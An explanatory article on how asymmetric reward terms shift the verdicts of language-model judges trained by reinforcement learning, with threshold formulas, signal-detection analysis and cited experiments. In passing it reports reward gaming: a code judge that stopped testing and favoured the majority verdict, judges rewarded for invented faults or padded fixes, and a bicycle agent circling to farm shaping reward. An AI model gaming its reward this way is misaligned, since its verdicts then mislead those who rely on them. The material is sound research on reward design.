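# How class-asymmetric rewards shift the verdicts of judges trained by reinforcement learning

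## What is a class-asymmetric reward, and where do trained judges meet one?

In machine learning, a judge is a language model that gives a verdict on a piece of work, such as whether a program has a bug, whether a source supports a claim, or whether a proof holds. Models now produce work much faster than people can check it, so organizations hand code review, content moderation and compliance review to other models, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes. Each item is either faulty or sound, and the judge can err by accusing a sound item (a false accusation) or by clearing a faulty one (a missed fault).

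Developers often train judges by reinforcement learning. They have the model answer many times, score each answer with a number called the reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward sometimes includes a class-asymmetric term, which is a part the judge can gain or lose under only one of the two verdicts, or can gain much more easily under one. Such a term might make the judge more or less likely to accuse, or teach it to accuse with too much confidence or without real grounds.

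Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two small models to judge short Python functions. One held-out test function should return the n-th term of an arithmetic progression with first term a and difference d. The sound version computes a + (n − 1)d, and the faulty version computes a + (n − 2)d. The judge reads the specification and one of the versions, then either answers that the function is correct or answers that it is buggy and gives an input that breaks it. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the sound version returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7. If the judge gives this input against the faulty version, a checking program runs both versions, compares the results and accepts the accusation.

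A judge can prove that a program is buggy by giving one input that breaks it, but it has no comparable evidence for the verdict "correct". A program is correct only if no input breaks it, and short of a formal proof, no finite set of tests can establish that. The problem also arises in practice. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its code judge on 1,046 programs that had passed a programming site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. The same asymmetry appears in other kinds of judging. One unsupported sentence is enough to fail a summary, while passing it requires checking every sentence. Similarly, one invalid step is enough to reject a proof. A designer who wants to reward evidence will therefore mostly find evidence for negative verdicts.

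### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Training starts with a set of items whose class the developer knows. The developer puts one item into a prompt, and the model writes several answers, each with some reasoning and a verdict. A program computes a reward for each answer. An optimizer then changes the model's parameters slightly to make higher-reward answers more probable and lower-reward answers less probable. The process repeats with the next item.

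What counts as "better" depends on the algorithm, which is usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training models on mathematics. An answer's advantage in GRPO is its reward minus the average reward of all the answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Before reinforcement learning, three of eight answers sampled from one of Bottman and Oblomkov's models gave an input that actually broke the faulty arithmetic function. Suppose the function were a training item, and an answer earned 1 if its input broke the function and 0 otherwise (a simpler reward than the one they used). The average reward would be 0.375, so the three successful answers would have an advantage of +0.625 and the other five would have −0.375. Any answer among those five that rightly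 called the function buggy but gave an input that didn't break it would get the same −0.375 as one that called the function correct.

If all eight answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. More generally, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, the length of the update is proportional to the spread of rewards within the group. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which here would turn +0.625 and −0.375 into about +1.29 and −0.77. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong, and proposes dropping it. Both code judges described so far were trained without the division, Bottman and Oblomkov's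 with groups of 8 answers and Deng and colleagues' with groups of 16.

The simplest reward for a judge is 1 when the verdict matches the known label and 0 when it does not. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training on this reward as the dominant method, and *J1* (2025), a judge that picks the better of two responses, is a typical case. This reward is symmetric. A judge that looks for faults earns 1 whether it correctly reports a fault or correctly reports none, and 0 for either a false alarm or a missed fault.

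### Four kinds of asymmetric term

Designers depart from that baseline in four main ways. The values below are invented, for a judge that must supply an input that makes the code fail whenever it calls the code incorrect.

| Reward | Faulty item: accuse, input works | Faulty item: accuse, input fails | Faulty item: clear | Sound item: accuse | Sound item: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
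| Evidence bonus | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Evidence gate | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty for missed faults only | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Unchecked payment for clearing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An evidence bonus adds an amount, written w, to the reward for a correct accusation when the evidence passes a check. *VULPO* (2025), which trains a detector of security vulnerabilities, uses such a bonus for vulnerable code. A correct verdict earns 1, and the detector can then earn up to 1 more for locating the vulnerable lines and up to 1 more for explaining the flaw. How asymmetric the bonus makes the reward depends on what the judge can earn on a sound item instead.

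*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained a fact-checking judge to decide whether a source document supports a claim. When the judge finds no support, it also picks one of six error types and suggests a fix. This diagnosis carries 0.15 of the weight in the reward. On an unsupported claim, any of the six error types earns 60% of the diagnosis mark, and any fix of ten characters or more earns the other 40%. On a supported claim, leaving the diagnosis blank earns the full mark. The best answer therefore earns the same on both kinds of claim, but the worst answer earns 30% of the mark on a supported claim, where it is a needless diagnosis, and nothing on an unsupported claim, where it is a blank.

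An evidence gate gives a correct accusation its full reward only if the evidence is valid, rather than adding a bonus. Deng and colleagues built one for their judge, ARBITER, which supports an accusation with a generator, a small program that prints an input meant to break the program being judged. On a faulty program, a correct verdict alone earns 0.05. A generator that runs adds 0.05, a legal input adds 0.10, an input that breaks the program adds 0.75, and naming the right type of failure brings the total to 1.00. A correct "Accepted" earns 1.00 without any evidence. They call the gate "necessarily asymmetric" because failing to find a counterexample cannot establish that a program is right.

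*SOPO* (2026) uses a graded reward to train a judge that marks the hallucinated passages in a text. On a clean text, the judge earns 1 for marking nothing. On a text with hallucinations, it earns between 0 and 1 depending on how well its marked passages overlap the actual hallucinations, so marking only the wrong sentences earns 0.

A bonus and a gate can both be described as "rewarding evidence", but they change the rewards differently. A bonus makes the highest reward for an accusation larger than the highest reward for a clearance. A gate leaves those two maximums equal but lowers the average reward for accusations, because some correct accusations will come with evidence that fails the check. There is therefore reason to expect a bonus to push a judge toward accusing and a gate to push it toward clearing.

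The simplest class-asymmetric reward adds a penalty for only one kind of error. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 whenever the judge accepted a faulty program, with no extra penalty for rejecting a correct one, because a mistaken "Accepted" can stop an automatic repair process before the program is fixed. They left the penalty out of the final model.

The remaining kind rewards one verdict without checking it. Bottman and Oblomkov give a fixed reward for "correct" whether or not the function is correct, and nothing for a failed counterexample. In most of their runs, a working counterexample earns more than "correct" does. They could have run the hidden tests, but chose not to so that every faulty program would stand in for one that real tests miss. They see the same structure in rewards for answering "I don't know". A claim that the function is faulty can also be rewarded regardless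 of the check, as when a scheme gives partial credit for a well-formed counterexample that the check has rejected.

### Telling skill from tilt

To tell whether any of these terms has changed a judge, we need both its hit rate, the share of faulty items it calls faulty, and its false-accusation rate, the share of sound items it calls faulty. Together, these rates are the judge's operating point. Accuracy combines them into one number, with weights set by the base rate, the share of all items that are faulty.

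The base rate of faulty code varies widely in this field. Bottman and Oblomkov used equal numbers of faulty and sound functions. Deng and colleagues trained ARBITER on 20,000 programs, 85% of them faulty, and tested it on a benchmark they built, where two thirds were faulty. The 1,046 programs that had passed a site's tests were all faulty, so a judge that called every program faulty would have had perfect accuracy on them without finding any bugs.

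Two invented judges show how much accuracy can hide:

| | Accuses faulty items | Accuses sound items | Accuracy at 50% faulty | Accuracy at 85% faulty | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 10% | 80% | 73% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Judge B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 87% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

Judges A and B have the same accuracy on a balanced set, although B calls three times as many sound items faulty. On a set where 85% of the items are faulty, B looks far better than A, and so does a judge that calls every item faulty, which scores 85%. The gap between A and B doesn't reflect any difference in ability.

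The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers. The theory treats the judge as if every item produced some amount of suspicion, and the judge accused whenever suspicion passed a fixed line. Faulty items produce more suspicion on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The index d′ (sensitivity) is the distance between the curves, in units of their spread. The index c (the criterion) is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-accusation rate, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

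$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For judge A, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives the values in the table. A judge with a positive c is reluctant to accuse, and one with a negative c is eager to. A tilt is a change in c with d′ unchanged. The judge becomes more or less ready to accuse, but its ability to tell faulty from sound stays the same.

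Real models differ in this way. Dong and colleagues compared two models on when to call a software tool and found similar balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.65 and 0.64. But one model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. AUROC, the most common summary of discrimination, does not capture this difference either. It is the chance that a random faulty item looks more suspicious than a random sound one, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models with identical AUROC can have very different criteria.

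*Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that a language model's criterion, c, can shift largely independently of d′. The study biased models' answers by such means as stating a base rate in the prompt. In the 14 comparisons where c had room to move, it shifted reliably every time, while d′ did so in 3. Over all 72 comparisons, d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Reordering the answer options moved c by 0.78, so a judge's criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model. A comparison of c before and after training therefore means little unless the prompt and the items stay the same, and a small change in d′ alongside a large change in c does not prove that the judge's skill changed.

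The formulas also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Well-trained judges often catch every planted fault, so researchers, including Chen and colleagues, move such rates slightly away from 0% or 100% before applying the formulas. Very high values of d′ depend partly on that adjustment.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

The worry about asymmetric rewards is that they produce judges that accuse too much, which can mean several things. A judge may simply accuse more often, in which case its hit rate and false-accusation rate both rise and c falls.

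A judge may instead accuse the same items as before but state more confidence. Both rates, d′ and c then stay the same. The change appears only in calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the judge is right. For example, accusations made at 95% confidence might be right 70% of the time. A reward can encourage this while treating both verdicts alike. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, add 0.15 times the stated confidence to the reward for a right verdict and subtract only 0.10 times the confidence for a wrong one.

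The accusations may instead rest on invented faults, such as a nonexistent bug or a contradiction that the source does not contain. The false-accusation rate will include some of these on sound items but none on faulty items, because a judge that accuses a faulty program for a made-up reason still scores a hit. Chen and colleagues address this by counting "right-reason hits", in which the judge names the requirement that the item violates.

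How much a judge can invent and still be rewarded depends on what the reward's check can detect. Running a program on a given input shows whether it fails, but Yuan and colleagues' check passes a ten-character fix regardless of its content. Even an executable check covers only what it executes, so the written diagnosis that accompanies ARBITER's counterexample earns no reward for being correct. Deng and colleagues treat a working counterexample as a proxy for a good diagnosis, not as proof of every claim in it.

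## Which verdict does the reward make optimal?

A judge gives its verdict without knowing an item's true class. Given what the judge can see, the item has some probability q of being faulty. For any sensible reward, there is a threshold value of q above which accusing earns more on average and below which clearing does. The threshold shows what a class-asymmetric term encourages, but not how closely a trained model will follow the threshold.

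### From a payoff table to a threshold

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for any two-way decision in which the two errors have different costs. For example, a bank may be better off refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer.

The same calculation works for rewards. Let A be the amount by which accusing beats clearing when the item is faulty, and B the amount by which clearing beats accusing when the item is sound. Accusing then gains A with probability q and loses B with probability 1 − q, so it is the better verdict when qA is larger than (1 − q)B, or

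$$q > \frac{B}{A + B}$$

If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, both A and B are 1 and the threshold is 1/2. Unequal stakes can move the threshold far from 1/2. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university deciding whether to support a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support carries a loss of 100 and a missed dropout a loss of 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or 0.091. The university should therefore offer support whenever the probability of dropout is above 0.091, even if the student will probably stay.

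The threshold depends only on the ratio of A to B, so doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. Elkan writes that a two-by-two table has "essentially only one degree of freedom" for making decisions. A designer who adds a bonus to A can therefore restore the old threshold by raising B in proportion, for instance with a larger penalty for false accusations.

The formula requires A and B to be positive, which Elkan calls the "reasonableness" conditions. If accusing a sound item gets at least as much reward as clearing it, and accusing a faulty item gets more reward than clearing it, the best policy is to accuse every item.

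### Thresholds for the asymmetric terms

The table below applies Elkan's rule to the kinds of reward described earlier. The thresholds are calculated from the rule and are not results from any of the papers. In the table, s is the probability that the judge's evidence passes the check when the item is faulty, so accusing a faulty item earns the evidence bonus w with probability s. The gate is strict, meaning that a correct accusation receives no reward if its evidence fails the check.

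| Reward | Faulty: accuse (average) | Faulty: clear | Sound: accuse | Sound: clear | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Evidence bonus w | 1 + ws | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/(2 + ws) | 0.385 at w = 1, s = 0.6 |
| Evidence gate | s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/(1 + s) | 0.625 at s = 0.6 |
| Penalty m for missed faults | 1 | −m | 0 | 1 | 1/(2 + m) | 0.4 at m = 0.5 |
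| Unchecked payment f for accusing | 1 + f | 0 | f | 1 | (1 − f)/2 | 0.35 at f = 0.3 |

The bonus and the gate shift the optimal verdict in opposite directions. The bonus makes it optimal to accuse an item that has a 40% chance of being faulty, while the gate makes it optimal to clear one that has a 60% chance.

Both thresholds fall as the judge gets better at producing evidence. If s rises from 0.3 to 0.9 during training, the gate's threshold drops from 0.77 to 0.53, which is nearly neutral, while the bonus's threshold drops from 0.43 to 0.34, further from neutral. A gate therefore distorts verdicts less as the judge's evidence improves, while a bonus distorts them more. Giving partial credit for correct accusations with failed evidence reduces the distortion from a gate. With a credit of 0.2, the threshold at s = 0.6 is 0.595 instead of 0.625.

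The unchecked payment f doesn't depend on s. It raises A and lowers B by the same amount, because the judge receives f even when it accuses a sound item. A payment of 0.3 therefore lowers the threshold further than an evidence bonus of 1 does at s = 0.6, and a payment of 1 or more makes it optimal to accuse every item.

### Payoffs as class weights

Elkan also proved that changing the payoffs is equivalent to changing the mix of classes in the training set. If a learning method accuses whenever it puts q above 1/2, the designer can move that threshold to t by multiplying the number of sound training items by t/(1 − t).

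This works because adding sound items to the training set lowers the odds that an item is faulty, q/(1 − q). With k times as many sound items, the odds for any given item are divided by k, provided the added items look like the sound items already there. A method that accuses above even odds then accuses only items whose original odds exceeded k. A threshold of t on the original q therefore requires k = t/(1 − t).

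The reward weights a faulty item A/B times as heavily as a sound one. This ratio is 1.6 for the bonus in the table, 0.6 for the gate and about 1.86 for the unchecked payment. The bonus therefore favours the same verdicts as a plain verdict reward would on a training set with 60% more faulty items, and the gate favours the same verdicts as a plain reward would on a set with 40% fewer.

The training mix can easily outweigh the asymmetric term. ARBITER's training set was 85% faulty programs, or 5.7 for every sound one. That mix alone lowers the threshold to 0.15, from 0.5 for a balanced set. A strict gate with s = 0.6 would raise it only to about 0.23.

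In a trial run on this set, Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its verdict. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The judge also mostly stopped testing the programs, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per answer to below one. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned to favour the majority verdict.

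Elkan did not recommend rebalancing in practice, because it had little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produced. Elkan instead recommended learning probabilities from the original data and then applying the threshold. This is harder with a judge that states only a verdict, because the reward has already shaped the judge's threshold.

Changing costs or rebalancing the data should alter a judge's readiness to accuse (c) but not its skill (d′). Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, tested this for conventional classifiers in one domain. Resampling the data, moving the decision threshold and adjusting the cost table all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-accusation rate, so these methods changed c but not d′.

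### When one option pays a sure amount

Sometimes one option earns the same reward whatever the truth is. Elkan discusses a dataset of German loan applicants whose cost table assigns 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to approving a bad one, and 0 to a right decision. Elkan calls the table incoherent because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether the customer was good or bad, so both refusals should have the same cost. Correcting the table changes the bank's calculated total, but the bank should still refuse when the chance of default is above 1/6.

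Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) is the classic treatment of a sure option. It lets a recognition system reject an item instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the rule of abstaining when the expected loss from the best guess exceeds the fixed loss from abstaining. Suppose a right verdict earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and declining to answer earns 0.7. The judge should then accuse when q is above 0.7, clear when q is below 0.3, and decline in between.

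*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces an even older, two-option version to Angstrom in 1922. Acting costs a fixed amount C, such as the price of a treatment, whether or not the problem is real. Failing to act on a real problem costs L. Acting is worthwhile when q is above C/L.

The reward that Bottman and Oblomkov gave their code judges has the same structure, with "correct" as the option whose reward is guaranteed. A verdict of "correct" receives r whether or not the function is faulty, while an accusation receives 1 only if its counterexample works. If the function is faulty with probability q, and the judge's counterexample to a faulty function works with probability s, then accusing has an average reward of qs. The judge should therefore accuse only when q exceeds r/s, which is about 0.83 when r = 0.5 and s = 0.6. If r is larger than s, the judge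 should never accuse, even when it is certain that the function is faulty.

### Which items change verdict

Moving the threshold changes the best verdict only for items whose q lies between the old and new thresholds. That range is 0.385 to 0.5 with the example bonus and 0.5 to 0.625 with the gate. A judge that is nearly always sure has few items in either range, so few of its verdicts should change.

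Signal detection theory can put numbers on this. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width and half the items are faulty, the criterion that earns most is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where t is the threshold. The same change in t therefore moves c less when d′ is large. The next table gives the rates this formula implies for three invented judges. The first number in each cell is the share of faulty items the judge accuses, and the second is the share of sound items it accuses.

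| Judge | Verdict only (t = 0.5) | Evidence bonus (t = 0.385) | Evidence gate (t = 0.625) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, d′ = 1 | 69% / 31% | 83% / 49% | 50% / 16% |
| Fair, d′ = 2 | 84% / 16% | 89% / 22% | 77% / 10% |
| Strong, d′ = 4 | 98% / 2% | 98% / 3% | 97% / 2% |

The bonus makes the weak judge call nearly half of all sound items flawed, up from 31%, but the strong judge changes its verdict on fewer than 1% of items. An experiment on easy items could therefore find no shift, even though the same reward would cause a large one on harder items.

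### When evidence is easier to find for obvious faults

So far s has been the same for every item. In practice, a judge is more likely to have valid evidence when the fault is obvious, so s rises with q. The threshold then depends on the value of s for borderline items, which will usually be lower than the average over all faulty items.

If s rises with q, the judge rarely collects the bonus or satisfies the gate on borderline items, so the bonus shifts the threshold less and the gate shifts it more. Suppose s equals q squared, so that evidence passes 81% of the time for faulty items at q = 0.9 but only 25% of the time at q = 0.5. With w = 1, the threshold under the bonus is 0.453, closer to neutral than the 0.385 found for a constant s of 0.6. Under the gate it is 0.682, further from neutral than the 0.625 found for the same constant s.

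If a judge can run the program and finds an input that breaks it, q and s are both near 1, and every reward in the table favours accusing. If it searches and finds nothing, s may be near 0 even though the code still looks suspicious. A bonus then leaves the threshold at about 1/2, but a strict gate raises it to nearly 1. ARBITER's gate is milder because a correct accusation still earns 0.20 when its input is legal but fails to break the program, so the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

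### Do trained models follow the payoffs?

These thresholds give the verdict that earns the most reward, but a model may not choose it. Yamin and colleagues asked small language models for the probability of an event, then gave them the penalty for each error and asked for a decision. The models often acted against their stated probabilities, and those probabilities shifted once the penalties appeared in the prompt. Reinforcement learning is different, since the model learns from scores and need not see the penalties, but the result is a reason not to assume that a judge has a stable q and acts on it. Errors in q also matter, since *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are estimates that contain errors.

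Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, offers a test with a known payoff table. The task is to triage security alerts in a simulated computer network. The model can close an alert as harmless, send it to a human for review, or call it malicious. Closing an alert corresponds to clearing an item, and an alert that shows a real attack corresponds to a faulty item. The verdict part of the reward is:

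| Verdict | Real attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Close | −1 | +1 |
| Send to review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If the chance of an attack is p, the expected reward is 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for review. As Canale points out, closing therefore has the higher expected reward when p is below 0.4. By the same arithmetic, calling the alert malicious is best above 0.5, so review is best only between 0.4 and 0.5. The full reward also has terms for the events the model cites, but these affect the choice only if good citations are easier to give under one verdict than another.

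Canale first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labelled examples (supervised tuning), then with GRPO. One version of the experiment left ten types of attack out of the training data. Six GRPO runs started from the same supervised model, some with different settings. For comparison, another model had a second pass of supervised tuning instead of GRPO.

| Training | Attack alerts closed, types left out of training | Attack alerts closed, familiar types | False alarms closed |
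|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Supervised, then GRPO (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |

GRPO made the model close more attacks and more false alarms, which is consistent with a shift toward clearing alerts. The second supervised pass reduced the share of attacks closed and left the share of false alarms closed unchanged, so the model got better at telling them apart.

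The threshold of 0.4 doesn't explain the increase by itself. A reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one would favour closing at any p below 0.5, so Canale's reward is, if anything, slightly less favourable to closing than a neutral one. The payoffs could have caused the increase only if the supervised model was more reluctant to close alerts than the reward warranted.

In another version of the experiment, the training data included all attack types. The supervised model closed 27% of the attack alerts in the test, and GRPO reduced this to 16%. With the same reward, GRPO had raised closures from a low starting point in the other version. Canale notes that the two versions ended in a similar range, as they would if GRPO pulled the model toward an operating point that the reward favours.

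Canale calls this a hypothesis. Testing it would require the model's estimate of p, but every tuned model stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer. Only one GRPO run included all attack types. In most groups of sampled answers, every answer earned the same reward, so only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups gave the model anything to learn from.

Two of the six runs multiplied the penalty for closing an attack by five, which had less effect than the theory predicts. By Elkan's rule, the larger penalty lowers the threshold for closing from 0.4 to about 0.15, which should make closures much rarer. On attack types left out of training, the two runs closed 43% and 70% of attack alerts, compared with 57% and 68% in the matching runs with the ordinary penalty. Canale attributes this partly to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a penalty's size.

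Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, dropped that division so that the size of each reward would matter. They trained a model to decide whether a conversation with an assistant is a suitable place for an advertisement. The reward is 1 for showing a suitable ad, −1 for missing the opportunity to show one, −2 for showing an unsuitable ad, and 1 for rightly showing none. By Elkan's rule, the model should show an ad only when its chance of being suitable is above 0.6.

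After supervised tuning, the model's rate of unsuitable ads was 75% lower than that of a prompted GPT-5, but it also caught 17% fewer of the real opportunities. After GRPO, it caught as many opportunities as GPT-5, and its rate of unsuitable ads was 39% lower than GPT-5's. GRPO thus made the model more likely to show ads, even though the reward penalized unsuitable ads most heavily.

On a related task, judging whether an ad was relevant to a conversation, the supervised model started out too permissive. It accepted 10% more of the relevant ads than GPT-5 did and 6% more of the irrelevant ones. After GRPO, it accepted 1% fewer of the relevant ads than GPT-5 and 13% fewer of the irrelevant ones. As in Canale's experiments, the direction of the change depended on where the model started. Comparing a judge before and after training can therefore mislead, because a reward that favours accusations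 may still reduce them in a judge that starts out accusing too much. Isolating the effect of a payoff requires comparing two runs that differ only in that payoff.

### Experiments that vary the cost of an error

*VIEScore2* (2026) describes a judge trained with GRPO to locate flaws in images. Its reward has an adjustable weight for false positives relative to missed flaws. Changing this weight traded precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) against recall (the share of real flaws the judge reports).

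*VULPO* varies the weight of a whole class, as in Elkan's theorem. Its training set pairs each piece of vulnerable code with the repaired version, so the classes are balanced. With equal rewards, the detector still drifted toward calling code safe, because recognizing a vulnerability is harder than recognizing safe code. Raising the weight on vulnerable code made the detector more likely to flag code as vulnerable. Its results improved up to a point, then worsened. In a separate comparison, adding only the weight raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 36.7% to 38.5%. F1 can rise because a detector that rarely flagged code now flags more of it, so the gain does not show that the detector got better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

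The most direct comparison comes from Deng and colleagues, who trained ARBITER with and without the 0.5 penalty for missed faults. They report precision and recall for the verdict "Accepted". On their harder test set, which has 420 faulty and 210 sound programs, those figures imply the following error counts and signal-detection indices:

| Penalty | Missed faults | False accusations | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
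| None | 46 (11%) | 49 (23%) | 1.96 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 31 (7%) | 78 (37%) | 1.78 | −0.56 |

The penalty made the judge more likely to accuse, as the threshold formula predicts. The change in c is more than three times its approximate sampling error, while the fall in d′ is about as large as its sampling error. The result is therefore mostly or entirely a shift in the judge's threshold, though with one training run per setting, some of it could be variation between runs. The effect was smaller on the easier test set, as expected with fewer doubtful cases. Missed faults there fell from 2 in 180 to none, and false accusations rose from 10 in 90 to 15.

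On the harder set, the penalty added a net 44 accusations, of which only 15 (34%) were right. That is below the judge's ideal threshold, which should be somewhere near 0.4 or 0.5. However, faulty programs were more common in training (85%) than in the test (two thirds). If the two sets differed only in that proportion, a group of programs that is 34% faulty in the test would be about 59% faulty in training, where accusing them would have increased the average reward.

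## Can an evidence bonus be added without changing the best verdict?

Developers usually add an evidence bonus to get better evidence, not more accusations. But a bonus that only accusations can earn also lowers the threshold for accusing. Reinforcement learning has an established theory of shaping rewards, which are extra rewards meant to guide a learner without changing which behavior is best. The theory guarantees that one kind of bonus is harmless, but that kind has no effect at all in the usual form of training for judges. However, a bonus only has to meet a weaker condition to leave the best verdict unchanged.

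### Potentials and the bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. They report that the program rode in circles around the starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The program earned reward on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

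Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions where every step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If each step toward the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so moving back and forth forever earns more than finishing. If each step back also loses an extra 3, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the extra reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer gives every state s (the situation at one step) a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

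$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount, a factor of at most 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Any policy (rule for choosing actions) that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse holds too.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along one episode that visits states s₀, s₁, and so on to s_N. With γ = 1 and three steps, the sum is

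$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope. In general,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and γ is below 1 with bounded potentials, the term γ^NΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The learner's actions can't affect its starting state, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

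Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the original rewards, any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Informally, suppose two routes between the same two states earn different amounts of extra reward. In some environment, the original rewards will favour the route with less extra reward by a margin smaller than that difference, so the extra reward will reverse the choice. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading the converse as ruling out all other bonuses. The converse means only that no other form is safe in every environment, and a judge's designer needs a bonus that is safe in just one.

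### Why the last state matters

A judge's task ends, so the term γ^NΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with a starting potential of 0 and two possible endings. One ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the extra reward, the first earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the learner should choose the zero-reward ending.

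As a remedy, Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The last step then cancels whatever bonus the learner has collected along the way. If the discount factor γ is below 1, the final potential has to be zero, because any other value would shrink with each step of delay and the learner could change its total by ending the episode sooner or later. If γ = 1, any fixed value works as long as it is the same for every ending.

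A judge's answer can end in an accusation or a clearance. Adding an evidence bonus to the final verdict is equivalent to giving a positive potential to one of these endings, an accusation with valid evidence, so the bonus isn't of the safe form. A judge can't collect the bonus repeatedly, since each answer earns it only once. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time milestone bonuses in general can still change which course of action is preferable.

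### A two-step judge

A bonus with the safe form is easy to construct. Suppose a judge submits an input meant to break a program, then gives its verdict without learning whether the input worked. A right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The designer sets the potential to 0.4 after a working input and to 0 everywhere else, with γ = 1. The judge earns 0.4 for submitting a working input, then loses that 0.4 at the verdict step, whichever verdict it gives.

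| Item | Input works? | Verdict | Reward at input step | Reward at verdict step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Yes | Accuse | +0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 |
| Faulty | Yes | Clear | +0.4 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0 |
| Faulty | No | Accuse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty | No | Clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | No | Accuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | No | Clear | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bonus cancels out within each answer, so the totals are the same as they would be without it, even though the judge never sees whether its input worked. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) uses the same cancellation to extend the theorem to navigation with a limited view.

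If the judge keeps the 0.4 bonus whenever it goes on to accuse, a correct accusation with a working input earns 1.4. If 60% of the judge's inputs work on faulty programs, the threshold for accusing drops from 0.5 to 1/2.24, or about 0.446.

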